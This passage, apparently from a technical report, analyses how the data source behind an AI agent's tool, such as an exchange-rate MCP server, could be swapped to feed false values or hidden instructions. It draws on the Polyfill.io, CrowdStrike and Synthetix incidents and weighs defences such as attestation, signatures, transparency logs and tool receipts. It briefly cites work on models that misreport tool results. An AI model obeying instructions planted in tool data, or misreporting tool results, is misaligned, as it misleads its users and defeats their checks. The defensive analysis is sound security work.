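Browsers already had a defence against altered scripts, called Subresource Integrity. A website's author puts the hash of an approved script into the page, and the browser refuses any script with a different hash. Six years before the attack, *Dynamic JavaScript and SRI* (2018) explained why this didn't suit Polyfill.io. For the same request, the service sent Firefox an almost empty script and Opera a much longer one, so a hash of Firefox's script would have blocked Opera's. The project acknowledged the problem in its documentation and said that varying the content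 was the point of the service. A stored hash has much the same problem with a live exchange rate, whose correct value varies with the hour instead of the browser.

The attackers tried to avoid notice. According to Sansec, the script did nothing when it detected a site administrator, and it delayed acting if it found an analytics service that might have recorded the redirect. In Sansec's published sample, a visitor who was already browsing the site had only a 10 to 20 percent chance of being selected, depending on the hour. A site owner who opened the page on an office computer would have seen nothing wrong. Complaints on the project's GitHub page quickly disappeared.

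Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for other companies, had been recording the scripts that its customers' visitors loaded. It did not know what to search for in these records until Sansec published the attackers' web addresses. It then found matches going back to 8 June, 17 days before Sansec's report. Sansec later linked the same actor to malware on other script-hosting domains since at least June 2023. ITPro's *Millions of sites could've been exposed in the Polyfill, BootCDN, Bootcss* puts the number of affected websites across four such services at nearly 500,000.

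Cutting off the source eventually worked. Cloudflare rewrote the links on sites it served so that they loaded Cloudflare's copy, and the domain's registrar then suspended the domain. Both measures became possible only after someone had identified the domain as hostile.

### CrowdStrike's faulty content file

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was an accident, but it is the clearest example of how the data a program uses can change even when its version is pinned. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that runs a program called a sensor on each computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers could choose to run the newest sensor or stay one or two versions behind. Cautious companies stayed behind so that bugs would be found before they upgraded.

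CrowdStrike customers could choose which sensor version to run, but that setting did not apply to Rapid Response Content, the company's name for its patterns for recognising new attacks. The sensor fetched these from CrowdStrike's cloud in numbered files. The company describes each file as configuration data and says that it "is not code". At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a new version of file 291, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then the update had hit 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*.

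CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the sensor since version 7.11, released in February. A definition file specified 21 input values for one kind of pattern, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This caused no trouble as long as every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st position, because the sensor then did not read that value. All the test cases had a wildcard there, as did the patterns that CrowdStrike released in March and April. A pattern in the July file required a comparison with the 21st value, so the sensor read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

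In the notation y = f(x, c, D), the code f was the same on 18 and 19 July, and only D had changed. Staying on an older sensor version didn't help anyone whose version was 7.11 or later, because it already contained the fault. Microsoft's certification programme missed the fault because it had tested each sensor release with the content files current at the time, which were harmless.

This case is closest to the fourth route, but none of the four fits exactly because the rightful operator published the bad file by mistake, not dishonestly. The problem was also obvious because the computers stopped working, whereas a swapped exchange rate produces no such signal.

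File 291 did harm without misleading anyone, by triggering a fault in the program that read it. This weakens one argument for dealing with code before data, which is that a hostile source can only send data and so has to mislead someone to do harm. An attacker who controls a tool's upstream source could look for similar faults in the tool server. Independent reviewers found that the File 291 fault didn't allow arbitrary writing to memory, so it could crash a machine but not obviously take it over, though other faults might be worse.

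CrowdStrike responded by releasing content in stages, to a small group of machines before larger ones, and by letting customers decide when and where to install it. In effect, customers can now hold back the data as well as the code. But holding it back means they receive patterns for new attacks later, and CrowdStrike had separated the patterns from the code to deliver them faster. Staged release also catches a bad file only if the early machines show symptoms. If file 291 had contained a plausible but useless pattern, the first group would have kept running and the file would have gone out to everyone.

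### Synthetix and the Korean won

The older case most like get_rate involves an actual exchange rate. Synthetix is a trading platform built from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Its users could trade tokens that tracked the prices of other assets, including sKRW, which tracked the Korean won. The contracts couldn't look up currency prices themselves. *Synthetix sKRW Oracle Malfunction* describes how a separate program, called an oracle, collected prices from several outside services, combined them and posted the result to the blockchain at fixed intervals.

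On 25 June 2019, one of those services began intermittently reporting the won at 1,000 times its true price. Synthetix says that the oracle should have discarded such an outlier. But an earlier outage, which its monitoring had missed, had left only two services supplying the won price. The oracle averaged the two prices, which gave about 500 times the correct price, and the contract accepted the result.

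A trading bot detected the error and traded in and out of sKRW, making more than a billion dollars in paper profits in less than an hour. Community members raised the alarm, and Synthetix stopped the oracle, which halted all trading. The bot's owner agreed to reverse the trades in exchange for a reward.

Nobody had altered the contracts, and they worked as designed. The usual oracle supplied a false value in the right format. If someone had caused the error deliberately, it would have been a typical swap by altered records. The bot's owner profited from the false rate without breaking into anything, so an attacker who can't alter a source may still gain by waiting for it to fail.

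Synthetix planned to rely more on Chainlink, a company that specialises in price feeds. Synthetix's *Update on XAG pricing incident* describes how human error later sent a wrong silver price to the platform through Chainlink's feed. Synthetix concluded that a wrong price put the platform at significant risk whatever its cause, and that the platform needed its own protections.

### No confirmed swap behind a live agent tool

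As of early October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker swapping the data source behind an agent tool in real use. ContextCrush and the Context Hub test were demonstrations. The postmark-mcp attack was real, but the attacker changed the code of the tool server package, which had previously been harmless.

One explanation is that such attacks are rare. MCP has existed only since late 2024, and an attacker who can get malicious code into a popular package has little need to tamper with exchange rates. Security researchers also have good reason to look for a first case, since finding one would attract a lot of attention.

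The other explanation is that they happen and nobody notices. Suppose that attackers have carried out 20 swaps, and that each had the same independent chance p of becoming public. The chance that none became public is

(1 − p)^20

If 20 swaps had occurred and each independently had a 50 percent chance of being reported, the chance of seeing no reports would be about one in a million. At 5 percent each, it would be 36 percent. The lack of reports is therefore strong evidence against 20 conspicuous swaps but very weak evidence against 20 quiet ones.

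How easily a swap is noticed depends largely on the payload. If a hidden instruction makes an agent delete files or pay a stranger, the victim has something to investigate, so the lack of reports probably means that successful attacks of this kind are uncommon. A false fact is much easier to miss. People noticed when the Korean won's exchange rate was wrong by a factor of hundreds, but if get_rate is wrong by 2 percent, a buyer may never find out, or may blame the market or the model, which is known to make mistakes.

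The usual reporting channels don't help much with false data. Vulnerability databases list software flaws by product and version, and a false number in a third party's rate table has no product or version. An operator who notices a changed answer may not know whether the code or the data caused it, unless the code is firmly pinned.

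## The case for verifying the running deployment and its connections

The check on get_rate's schema and image misses a changed RATES_URL because an image digest doesn't cover the environment variables in effect at start-up. The digest also omits files mounted from outside the container, how the container looks up domain names, and which machines it may contact. An operator can measure or restrict all of these. In the notation y = f(x, c, D), the proposal is to verify the settings c and the connection to D as well as the code f.

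Many companies run containers with Kubernetes, a system that starts them in groups called pods. Its control plane sends each machine a pod spec, which lists the images to start and their settings. According to the *Security overview* from Edgeless Systems, which makes a product for protecting pods called Contrast, a cloud insider can use the control plane to alter environment variables and mounts. Microsoft's *Secure containerized environments with updated threat matrix for Kubernetes* (2021) describes how an attacker who can edit one configuration object can poison the cluster's name service and take over the network identity of other services. The tool server would then look up the correct name but connect to the wrong machine. TLS should still prevent this for a public rate service, unless RATES_URL is a plain "http://" address.

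### From a pod spec to a signed report

Remote attestation gives a distant user hardware-signed evidence of what software a machine is running and how it is configured. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, even from the cloud company that owns the hardware.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, describe a system called dstack-capsule that attests individual pods. For get_rate it would work as follows:

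1. The operator writes a pod spec that contains the image digest and the value of RATES_URL.
2. A program on the protected machine, called the agent, puts the pod spec into a standard form with sorted fields and no stray spaces, so that the same description always gives the same bytes.
3. The agent hashes the result with SHA-384.
4. It combines this hash with the pod's identifiers and any data supplied by the caller, and hashes them again.
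5. The processor signs the second hash together with measurements of the firmware, the operating system and the agent. Intel calls the signed report a quote.
6. The user's verifier checks that the signature comes from genuine Intel hardware, that the operating system is on an approved list, that the recorded start-up events are as expected, and that the pod's hash matches one computed from the approved pod spec.

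The part of the standard form that matters here might look like this:

```json
{"containers":[{"env":[{"name":"RATES_URL","value":"https://rates.example/v1"}],"image":"registry.example/get-rate@sha256:...","name":"get-rate"}]}
```

If an intruder changes the address to one they control, the hash changes and the last check fails. The image digest stays the same, but it is now only one field in a larger description.

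A verifier also has to check that the report is new. In Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast*, the signed report includes a nonce, a random number used once, so an attacker can't reuse an old report. In *Arca* (2026), a design for AMD processors, the verifier likewise checks the nonce, along with the signature and AMD's certificate chain, and then compares the measurement with a stored hash.

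In dstack-capsule, the agent supplies a hash of the pod spec, and the processor signs it without reading the spec. The result is only as trustworthy as the agent, so the signed quote also includes a measurement of the agent.

Verifying the running deployment and its connections would help most where someone else hosts get_rate. The host would have to publish the pod spec, and the company would have to decide whether the address in it belongs to a rate service it trusts. The company would also have to verify every copy of the server that might answer.

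### Settings that the hash leaves out

All of this depends on the measured description including the value of RATES_URL, which common ways of deploying software leave out. In Kubernetes, a pod spec can contain just a reference to a setting stored in a separate object, so someone could edit the stored address without changing the pod spec's hash. Yang and colleagues also allow custom scripts for producing the standard form. Such a script could presumably drop the environment variables, so a verifier has to know which script the pod used.

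The clearest example comes from the original dstack, on which dstack-capsule builds. Dstack measures a file called app-compose.json, which lists the names of the environment variables that an application accepts. The values are sent separately, encrypted with a public key. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) found that anyone with access to the host could obtain this key and replace the encrypted values with their own. The protected machine would accept them as long as the names were on the list. If RATES_URL were on the list, an attacker with host access could redirect get_rate and the attestation would still pass.

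Developers are likely to make this mistake because the documentation leads them towards it. Phala's *Environment Variables*, a guide from the company behind dstack, tells them never to set environment variables directly in the compose file, and its examples pass a DATABASE_URL as an encrypted secret. Encryption is sensible there because the address contains a password, but a database address is also the kind of setting that an upstream swap changes. An operator can avoid the problem by writing the address openly in the measured file and encrypting only the password.

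In response to the audit, Phala planned a launch token to protect the values. Phala's current interface has one, and the token's hash goes in the compose file. Such a token should stop a host who doesn't know it, but it wouldn't stop the developer who deployed the tool. A user of someone else's get_rate is relying on that developer.

zkSecurity found a similar gap for images. According to Phala's *Verify your application*, a matching compose hash proves exactly which images are running. The auditors showed that this is true only if the file names each image by digest, because the compose hash stays the same when someone moves a tag to another image. Phala agreed to make digests mandatory for production in its documentation.

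CNCF's *Automating confidential containers CoCo infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026), from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes a start-up document for pods in Confidential Containers (CoCo), the main existing project for protected pods. The document includes a policy on images, and attestation verifies the document. Yang and colleagues' claim that CoCo attests the operating system but not the images or settings therefore seems too strong. Contrast goes further. According to Edgeless Systems' *Policies*, it generates a policy from the pod spec that fixes the image digests, the program's arguments and the permitted environment variables, and the hash of that policy goes into the signed report.

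Edgeless Systems also lists what Contrast misses. Contrast doesn't check the integrity of mounted configuration files, so an insider could change a RATES_URL that get_rate reads from one. The machine may also omit an approved variable. The tool server would then fall back on the default address in its image, which might belong to a service with dummy data. Edgeless Systems says the untrusted host still controls name lookups and most network settings, because these vary too much between clusters to predict. Slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, describe the same difficulty with some environment variables. Kubernetes fills them in at run time, so a policy has to tolerate some variation.

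### Flaws in the verifiers, and the measured cost

Attestation also adds complicated software that can have faults. Phala disclosed in its *dstack Security Update* (2026) that its verification library had not required a check on the identity of the component that signs quotes, so a verifier could have accepted a quote from an unauthorised signer. The library also reported outdated or revoked platforms without rejecting them. Phala fixed both faults and found no sign of exploitation. Configuration can also introduce weaknesses. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns customers not to use the default policy for confidential containers in production because it is too permissive.

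The measured overheads are modest. Yang and colleagues compared dstack-capsule with CoCo on servers with 64 GB of memory:

| Measurement | dstack-capsule | CoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start a pod, with the image already downloaded | 6.25 seconds | 8.85 seconds |
| Extra memory for each idle pod | About 2 MB, after a shared 793 MB | About 2,075 MB |
| Time to produce a quote | About 24 milliseconds | Not reported |

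CoCo uses more memory because it gives each pod its own virtual machine, which also isolates pods from one another more strongly. The 24 milliseconds don't include sending the quote to a verifier, but a client that verifies once per connection would still hardly notice the delay. The researchers work for OPPO and Phala, which developed the system. They averaged start-up time over only five runs. They didn't report the speed of the encrypted network that enforces restrictions on outgoing traffic, because their test machines shared one network card, so its overhead is unknown.

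### Allow-lists for outgoing connections

An outgoing allow-list names the destinations a container may contact, and the network blocks everything else. If get_rate may contact only rates.example and an intruder points RATES_URL at another domain, the network blocks the connection, and the buyer sees an error instead of a false quote.

Such lists are easy to use with tool servers. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes ToolHive, the company's program for running tool servers in containers. A single ToolHive option applies a ready-made list to the GitHub server. The servers in *MCP-Atlas* also ran behind such lists, so the lists are workable for many kinds of tool, although the benchmark didn't test them against attackers.

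An administrator who can edit both RATES_URL and the list can bypass this restriction. In dstack-capsule the list is part of the pod spec, so changing it changes the attested hash. A company without attestation can at least have different people control RATES_URL and the list. The list also has to be narrow, because if it permits a storage service where anyone can rent space, the attacker can put a false rate table there.

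The operator must also choose between listing domain names and listing IP addresses. A list of domain names still works when the rate service moves to a new machine, but it allows connections to a domain that an attacker has seized. A list of IP addresses blocks those connections if the seized domain now points to a different address, but it also blocks the legitimate provider after a change of hosting company. Many services use large content delivery networks, whose addresses change often and are shared by thousands of other customers, perhaps including the attacker. Neither kind of list stops someone who diverts traffic on its way to the correct address.

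### Pinning the provider's public key

An attacker who seizes a domain can get a new certificate for it, but normally can't obtain the old owner's private key. With public-key pinning, the operator stores a hash of the rate service's public key, and get_rate refuses any connection that presents a different key, even if the certificate is valid. This blocks attacks that use a seized domain or diverted traffic. It also blocks attacks that change RATES_URL, unless the intruder can change the pin too, so the pin belongs in the image or the measured pod spec.

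Pinning can cut customers off when an honest provider changes its key. A provider can keep the same key when it renews a certificate, but many automated systems create a new one each time, and a content delivery network may use its own keys. A provider that suspects its key was stolen should replace it immediately, but every customer with only the old pin would then lose the service. The major browsers once let websites set pins for their visitors but later dropped the feature, partly because a mistake could lock visitors out for weeks.

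The usual remedy is for the provider to announce a backup key in advance and for customers to pin it alongside the current one. This is realistic for a paid service with a contract, but less so for a free one that doesn't know who its users are. An operator can pin the certificate authority's key instead. That survives most routine changes, but an attacker who gets a certificate from the same authority will pass the check.

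### Monitoring domains and certificates

Monitoring can alert a company to a problem, but it doesn't block connections. The company can watch the public registration record for rates.example, which lists the domain's expiry date and name servers. If the provider forgets to renew the domain, the company may be able to warn them before an attacker registers it. The company can also watch the public certificate logs. Certificate authorities record new certificates there because major browsers reject unlogged ones, so a certificate that an attacker obtains for rates.example should appear in the logs.

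The alarm may come after get_rate has returned a false rate, and an attack can be over in minutes. Routine renewals and new certificates after a change of host also appear in the logs, so someone has to tell them apart from an attack, perhaps by calling the provider.

Of these measures, only monitoring might give warning of a change of operator. Polyfill.io was sold about four months before the earliest known traces of the attack, but many sites kept using it despite its creator's public warning. Other sales may leave no trace, because registration records often hide the owner's name and a buyer can acquire the company that holds the domain.

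### The four routes again

The table shows how far each measure gets against the false rate of 1.1220:

| Measure | Changed setting | Seized domain or diverted traffic | Altered records | Dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attesting the deployment | Caught if the hash covers the value of RATES_URL | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Allow-list of names | Caught if the new domain is not listed | Passes | Passes | Passes |
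| Allow-list of network addresses | Caught if the new address is not listed | Catches a domain that leads to a new address, but not diverted traffic | Passes | Passes |
| Pinned public key | Caught if the intruder can't change the pin | Caught unless the attacker has the old key | Passes | Passes, unless a new owner lacks the old key |
| Monitoring | No alarm | Alarm, possibly too late | No alarm | Alarm only if public records change |

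Together, the measures cover the first two routes well but do little against the other two.

### Attesting the provider's servers too

Supporters of attestation can reply that measurement should extend to the rate service, which should attest its own servers. zkSecurity describes a mechanism for this in dstack, which puts a quote inside a TLS certificate and binds the certificate's public key into the quote. As the client, get_rate would check the certificate and the quote, then confirm that the key in the certificate matches the one in the quote. Without this last check, an attacker could copy a genuine quote into their own certificate. The method also avoids the main problem with pinning. The provider can change its key or move to another attested machine, because get_rate checks which software holds the key instead of relying on one fixed key.

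This requires much more of the provider than a certificate does. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes what outsiders need to verify the system's own key-management service. The developers publish the source code, make the build reproducible so others can confirm that the program matches the code, publish the digest of each valid program, and run every copy in a TEE. A rate service would have to do the same, and someone would have to review the code. Its staff would also have to give up direct access to the live database, and each software update would need a newly approved digest. A bank may not want to publish its pricing code, and a volunteer running a free service is unlikely to do this much work.

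A provider that took all these steps would prevent some attacks. An intruder on the host machine couldn't edit the protected database directly, and the operator couldn't secretly add 2 percent to the rate in the code. But the rate service still depends on its own data sources. If it averages quotes from banks, attestation shows that it averaged them correctly, not that the banks sent true quotes. If an employee can correct rates through an approved screen, the attested program will accept a false rate of 1.1220 from that employee just as it would accept a genuine correction.

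## The case for having the publisher sign the data

Attestation lets customers check which program is running. Supporters of signed data would rather check the answer itself, because a customer who needs the euro rate doesn't care which program relayed it, as long as it is the rate that the rate service published. If the rate service signs each answer, customers can check it without trusting the tool server, its settings or the network in between. Linux distributions have long signed their packages in the same way and let universities and volunteers host the copies, because a dishonest host can't alter a package without breaking its signature.

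### What a check on an answer can establish

Calling an answer "verified" can mean at least four different things:

- Origin means that the answer came from the party the customer had in mind. It fails when get_rate contacts an impostor.
- Integrity in transit means that nobody changed the answer after it left that party.
- Freshness means that the answer is current, not an old valid copy sent again. Last week's rate has a perfectly good origin, and nobody has altered it.
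- Consistency means that the publisher gives every customer the same answer to the same question. A rate service could quote 1.1220 to one company and 1.1000 to everyone else.

A fifth property is whether the data is true, and a signature can't establish that. Signing is a calculation on bytes, so it works equally well on 1.1220 and 1.1000.

TLS already verifies the data's origin and integrity, but only between the two ends of one connection. Once the connection closes, the tool server has the data but no proof of its source that it could show to anyone else. A publisher's signature stays with the data, so the tool's host can store and forward the signed data, and an auditor can check it a year later.

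### A signed response for get_rate

The usual format for signing web traffic comes from IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures*, a 2024 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force. The signer picks the parts of a message that matter, writes them out as a text in a fixed form, signs that text, and sends the signature along in the message's headers. A response can also cover parts of the request it answers. For get_rate, the text could look like this:

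```
"@status": 200
"content-digest": sha-256=:...:
"@method";req: GET
"@target-uri";req: https://rates.example/v1?base=EUR&quote=USD
"@signature-params": ("@status" "content-digest" "@method";req "@target-uri";req);created=1791363600;expires=1791363660;keyid="rates-key-1"
```

The lines marked "req" come from the request. The two long numbers are 09:00 UTC on 7 October 2026 and one minute later, in seconds since 1970. The rate doesn't appear because the standard has no way to sign a message's content directly. The signer instead includes a hash of the content, which the verifier must compare with its own hash of the content it received.

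The signature needs to cover the query, the value, the time and an expiry, because each omission gives an attacker an opening:

- Without the query, the attacker can answer a question about the euro with a genuine signed rate for the pound.
- Without the hash of the content, the attacker can keep the signed headers and write any rate underneath.
- Without the time, the attacker can send last month's rate.
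- Without an expiry, every customer has to guess how old is too old.

A shorter validity period also leaves an attacker who controls the network fewer rates to choose from. If a rate is valid for a day, the attacker can pick the most favourable one from the last day, whereas a validity period of one minute limits the choice to rates from the last minute.

The customer can also send a nonce with the query, as in remote attestation, and have the publisher sign the nonce and the answer together. The customer can then reject an old answer immediately, without relying on clocks. But the publisher has to sign every response separately, whereas with an expiry it can sign one rate a minute and let anyone copy it.

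If the company runs get_rate itself, the tool server can check the publisher's signature. If someone else hosts get_rate, the company has to check the signature itself, so the host must forward the whole signed response and not just the number.

Relays often reformat messages on the way. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) deals with this problem for replies from model providers. Relays reorder fields, change the spacing or reassemble a reply that arrived in pieces. All of this is harmless, but it breaks a signature over the raw bytes. The proposed remedy is to reduce each message to a standard form first and then sign

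b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t the turn in the conversation, q the request, c the part of the reply that determines what the agent will do, κ the standard form and H a hash function. The design wrongly rejected none of the harmlessly reformatted traffic in its tests. It leaves ordinary prose unsigned because it protects only the tool calls that a model requests. A rate service could sign a similarly short form containing the currencies, the rate and the times. A documentation service such as Context7 couldn't, because an attacker can put an instruction in any sentence of the prose.

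Some relays change the content on purpose, for example by rounding a rate. In *AEX* (2026), another design for model services, the original provider signs its output, and each relay signs hashes of what it received and what it passed on. A customer can then see which party changed the content.

### Replay and stolen keys

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for secure software updates that addresses replay attacks. In a rollback attack, someone gets a client to install an older version than one it already knows about. In a freeze attack, someone keeps sending the same outdated list of files so that the client never learns of a new one. According to an early TUF specification, an attacker who controls the connection can always block an update, so the aim is for the client to notice.

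TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

1. The root role signs a list of the keys that all the roles use. Several people hold root keys, normally offline, and a set number of them must sign together.
2. The targets role signs the hashes of the files on offer.
3. The snapshot role signs the version numbers of the current lists, so that nobody can combine an old list with a new one.
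4. The timestamp role signs a pointer to the latest snapshot, and this signature expires soon, perhaps after a day.

The client fetches the timestamp file first. It stops if that file has expired or has a lower version number than the previous one. Otherwise, it fetches the snapshot, then the targets list, and then the data file.

The publisher has to renew the timestamp file even when nothing has changed. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these renewals heartbeats and describes them as the most controversial part of the design, because they guard against a fairly narrow threat. That may be fair for software, since last week's version usually still works, but the threat is not narrow for get_rate, because last week's exchange rate is wrong.

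Dividing the roles limits what a thief can do with one key. Someone with only the timestamp key can hide new files for a while but can't add a false one. Someone with only the targets key can sign a false list, but clients won't see it until the snapshot and timestamp roles announce it. Uptane, a standard for vehicle software updates, uses the same roles for this reason and lets the root role revoke the other keys.

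Much of this protection depends on software changing slowly. A publisher with one release a month can keep the targets key in a safe, but a service that publishes a new rate every minute has to keep its signing key on a connected machine, where a program uses it automatically. Special hardware can stop an intruder from copying the key, but not from making the program sign a false rate such as 1.1220. TUF's offline root key is still useful here because it can authorize a replacement for a stolen signing key. Separate keys for separate data also help, because someone who steals a key that signs only euro rates can't use it to sign false yen rates.

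The rollback check also works poorly for MCP servers, because it requires a client to remember the highest version number it has seen. Copies of a server may not share storage, so a newly started copy of get_rate has no earlier version number to compare against and can rely only on the expiry time to reject old data.

An attacker can also use version numbers to make customers reject genuine data. The Update Framework lists the fast-forward attack, in which someone raises a version number far above its current value. An attacker who could use the rate service's key for one minute could sign a rate with the highest version number the format allows. Every copy of get_rate that received this rate would then reject genuine rates as out of date. To recover, the root key holders would have to issue a new signing key, and customers would have to reset their stored version numbers.

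### Public logs and the same answer for everyone

A publisher can still sign a rate of 1.1220 for one customer and 1.1000 for the others in the same minute, and both would pass signature and freshness checks. A transparency log makes this much harder to hide. The log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove one without leaving evidence. Certificate authorities and Sigstore already use such logs.

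The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single value remains, called the root. (It has nothing to do with TUF's root keys.) A change to any entry would change the root. This arrangement is called a Merkle tree, and it allows short proofs. To prove that a rate is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the customer recomputes the root from the rate and these hashes. The number of levels for n entries is

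⌈log₂ n⌉

For one million entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, because 2^19 is 524,288 and 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. A service that publishes 150 currencies every hour adds 3,600 entries a day and reaches a million in about nine months. Each doubling after that adds one hash to the proof.

The operator can prove in a similar way that today's log contains all of yesterday's log unchanged. Independent organisations called witnesses check this proof and sign the root. An operator who wanted to show one log to the victim and another to everyone else would need the witnesses to sign both.

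If get_rate accepts a rate only with a proof that it is in the witnessed log, a rate service can cheat one customer only by publishing the false rate there. Anyone who reads the log can then find two different euro rates for 09:00. The victim's proof doesn't reveal this, because it shows only that 1.1220 is in the log, not that it is the only euro rate for 09:00. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), a proposal for logging what agents do, describes the same gap. A log that returns ten matching entries and withholds ten others passes every check on the ten it returns.

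Figuera lists three remedies. The log can sign a statement that its answer is complete, the customer can download the whole log and search it, or publishers can use several logs at once. Downloading is practical for exchange rates, although somebody still has to read the log. At 100 bytes per entry, a year of hourly rates for 150 currencies takes about 130 megabytes.

Some logs are also slow because they add entries in batches, so Figuera lets a service answer first and submit its record in the background. A buyer who can't wait for the proof would act on the rate without it, and the log would then provide evidence too late to protect the buyer.

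### Proofs about publishers that sign nothing

Many publishers don't sign their answers, either because of the cost or because they don't want to be held to them. A recording of an ordinary TLS connection can't replace a signature, because both ends hold the same session keys. The tool server could invent a reply, encrypt it and claim that the rate service sent it.

TLSNotary gets around this by bringing in a third party. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, used it to prove what outside services had told an agent whose host might be dishonest. For get_rate it would work as follows:

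1. The tool server and a notary jointly act as the client in a TLS connection to rates.example. Each holds only part of the client's secrets, so neither can complete the session alone.
2. The tool server alone can read the reply.
3. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of the exchange without revealing them.
4. The tool server shows the company the part containing the rate and keeps the rest hidden, including its password for the service.
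5. The company checks the notary's signature, the domain and the part it can see.

Methods often called zkTLS can prove which domain supplied a number, and the rate service's operator doesn't have to change anything or even know they are in use. The name comes from zero-knowledge proofs, which show that hidden data has a certain property without revealing the data. These methods suit a get_rate that someone else hosts, because the company can't see RATES_URL but can check the domain in the proof.

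The proof depends on the notary. If the notary helps the tool server cheat, or loses its signing key, the server can present a proof of a conversation that never took place. Grigor and colleagues suggest dividing the role among several notaries or running the notary in protected hardware. They also assume that the outside service behaves correctly and acknowledge that their scheme doesn't guarantee freshness. A dishonest host could request the rate every hour and present only the proof with the most favorable rate.

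A method with less overhead uses a TEE proxy, a relay program in protected hardware that forwards the request and attests to the response. The proxy sees everything unencrypted, which is fine for a public exchange rate. The researchers built a trading agent that gets its market data through such a proxy and uses a notary only for its calls to a language model, because those calls carry secrets.

They measured the delay on calls to language models, using requests of 500 bytes and replies of 1 kilobyte:

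| Service called | Direct | TEE proxy | Notary, first message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |

Later messages take longer because each one resends the whole conversation. A rate lookup has no conversation to resend, so the figures for the first message are the better guide. The extra time for that message is roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, plus about 1.5 seconds to set up a session. That delay is tolerable for a purchasing agent that asks a few times a day, but a rate service that normally answers in 50 milliseconds would take more than ten times as long.

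*TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to routing companies, which connect agents to many outside services and hold the passwords for those services. The agent and the router together act as the TLS client, so the agent can check for itself which service is answering, and only the agent can read the full reply. Assembling the joint request adds 0.19 seconds and 0.58 megabytes of traffic. The reported traffic increase is 1.36 percent, which implies a total of around 43 megabytes, presumably mostly for setting up the connection. *TrustedARI* also assumes that the service is honest, and it explicitly excludes attacks through what a tool returns.

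### Receipts, and who signs them

Several other projects sign records of tool calls, often under the name of receipts. They differ in who holds the key, and so in what a valid signature proves:

| Record | Who signs | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed response | The rate service | The query, the rate, the time and the expiry |
| Notary proof | The notary | The exchange between the tool server and a domain |
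| Signed tool call | The model's provider | The model's request to use get_rate |
| Signed envelope | A program wrapped around the tool | The value that the tool returned |
| Runtime receipt | The program that runs the agent | The request and the answer as that program saw them |
| Service receipt | The tool server | The request it received and the answer it gave |

Only the rate service's signature and the notary's show which source the data came from, not just which tool server returned it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, describes signed tool calls, which show which model requested which tool and with what arguments but don't cover the tool's answer. The signed envelope comes from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do. The envelope lets a later tool confirm that a value came from an earlier one, but the wrapper signs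 only after the earlier tool has fetched the rate.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses runtime receipts to catch models that invent or misreport tool results. With a swapped rate service, his system would do the following:

1. The agent's runtime, the program that carries out the model's requests, calls get_rate and receives 1.1220.
2. It hashes the request and the answer, adds the time, and computes an HMAC over them, which is a hash that depends on a secret key. The model doesn't have this key. The runtime also notes the main facts in the answer, here the rate.
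3. The model writes that a euro costs 1.1220 dollars and cites the receipt.
4. A checker confirms the HMAC, compares 1.1220 with 1.1220 and marks the claim "Fully Verified".

Every step works as intended. The receipt accurately records the false rate that the runtime received. If the model had written the correct rate, 1.1000, the checker should have flagged it as a mismatch with the receipt.

Basu lists compromised tools among the threats his system doesn't address and warns that an attacker who controls a tool's data could get misinformation marked as fully verified. In his tests on 1,800 constructed responses, the system caught 91 percent of the planted errors, wrongly flagged 4 percent of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds. Claims marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7 percent of the time, and most of the other 1.3 percent were wrong because the tool's output contained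 wrong data. That error rate can't be used to predict the effect of an upstream swap, because the tools were simulated and nobody was attacking their data.

Other designs strengthen the record of what an agent received, but don't show whether the data was genuine. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, moves the signing key out of the agent's program into a separate proxy and keeps the receipts in a Merkle tree. His system rejected all 200 altered receipts in a test, but he doesn't claim that it defends against a server that falsely reports success. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tie each statement in an agent's answer to the exact passage and source version behind it. Their system detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to attach a record to the wrong statement, run or source. They assume that the program recording the passages is trustworthy, and they test separately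 whether a passage supports the statement. After an upstream swap, these records would help investigators identify which of the agent's statements relied on the false version.

In Figuera's Sello protocol, the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log. This protects the owner against an agent, or a company running the agent, that falsifies its own records. A signed receipt is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create. But the agent calls get_rate's server, not the rate service behind it, so the receipt proves that the server returned 1.1220 but doesn't show where the number came from. The rate service could in principle issue receipts to the tool server as well. According to Figuera, no services have adopted the protocol.

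### A valid signature on a false rate

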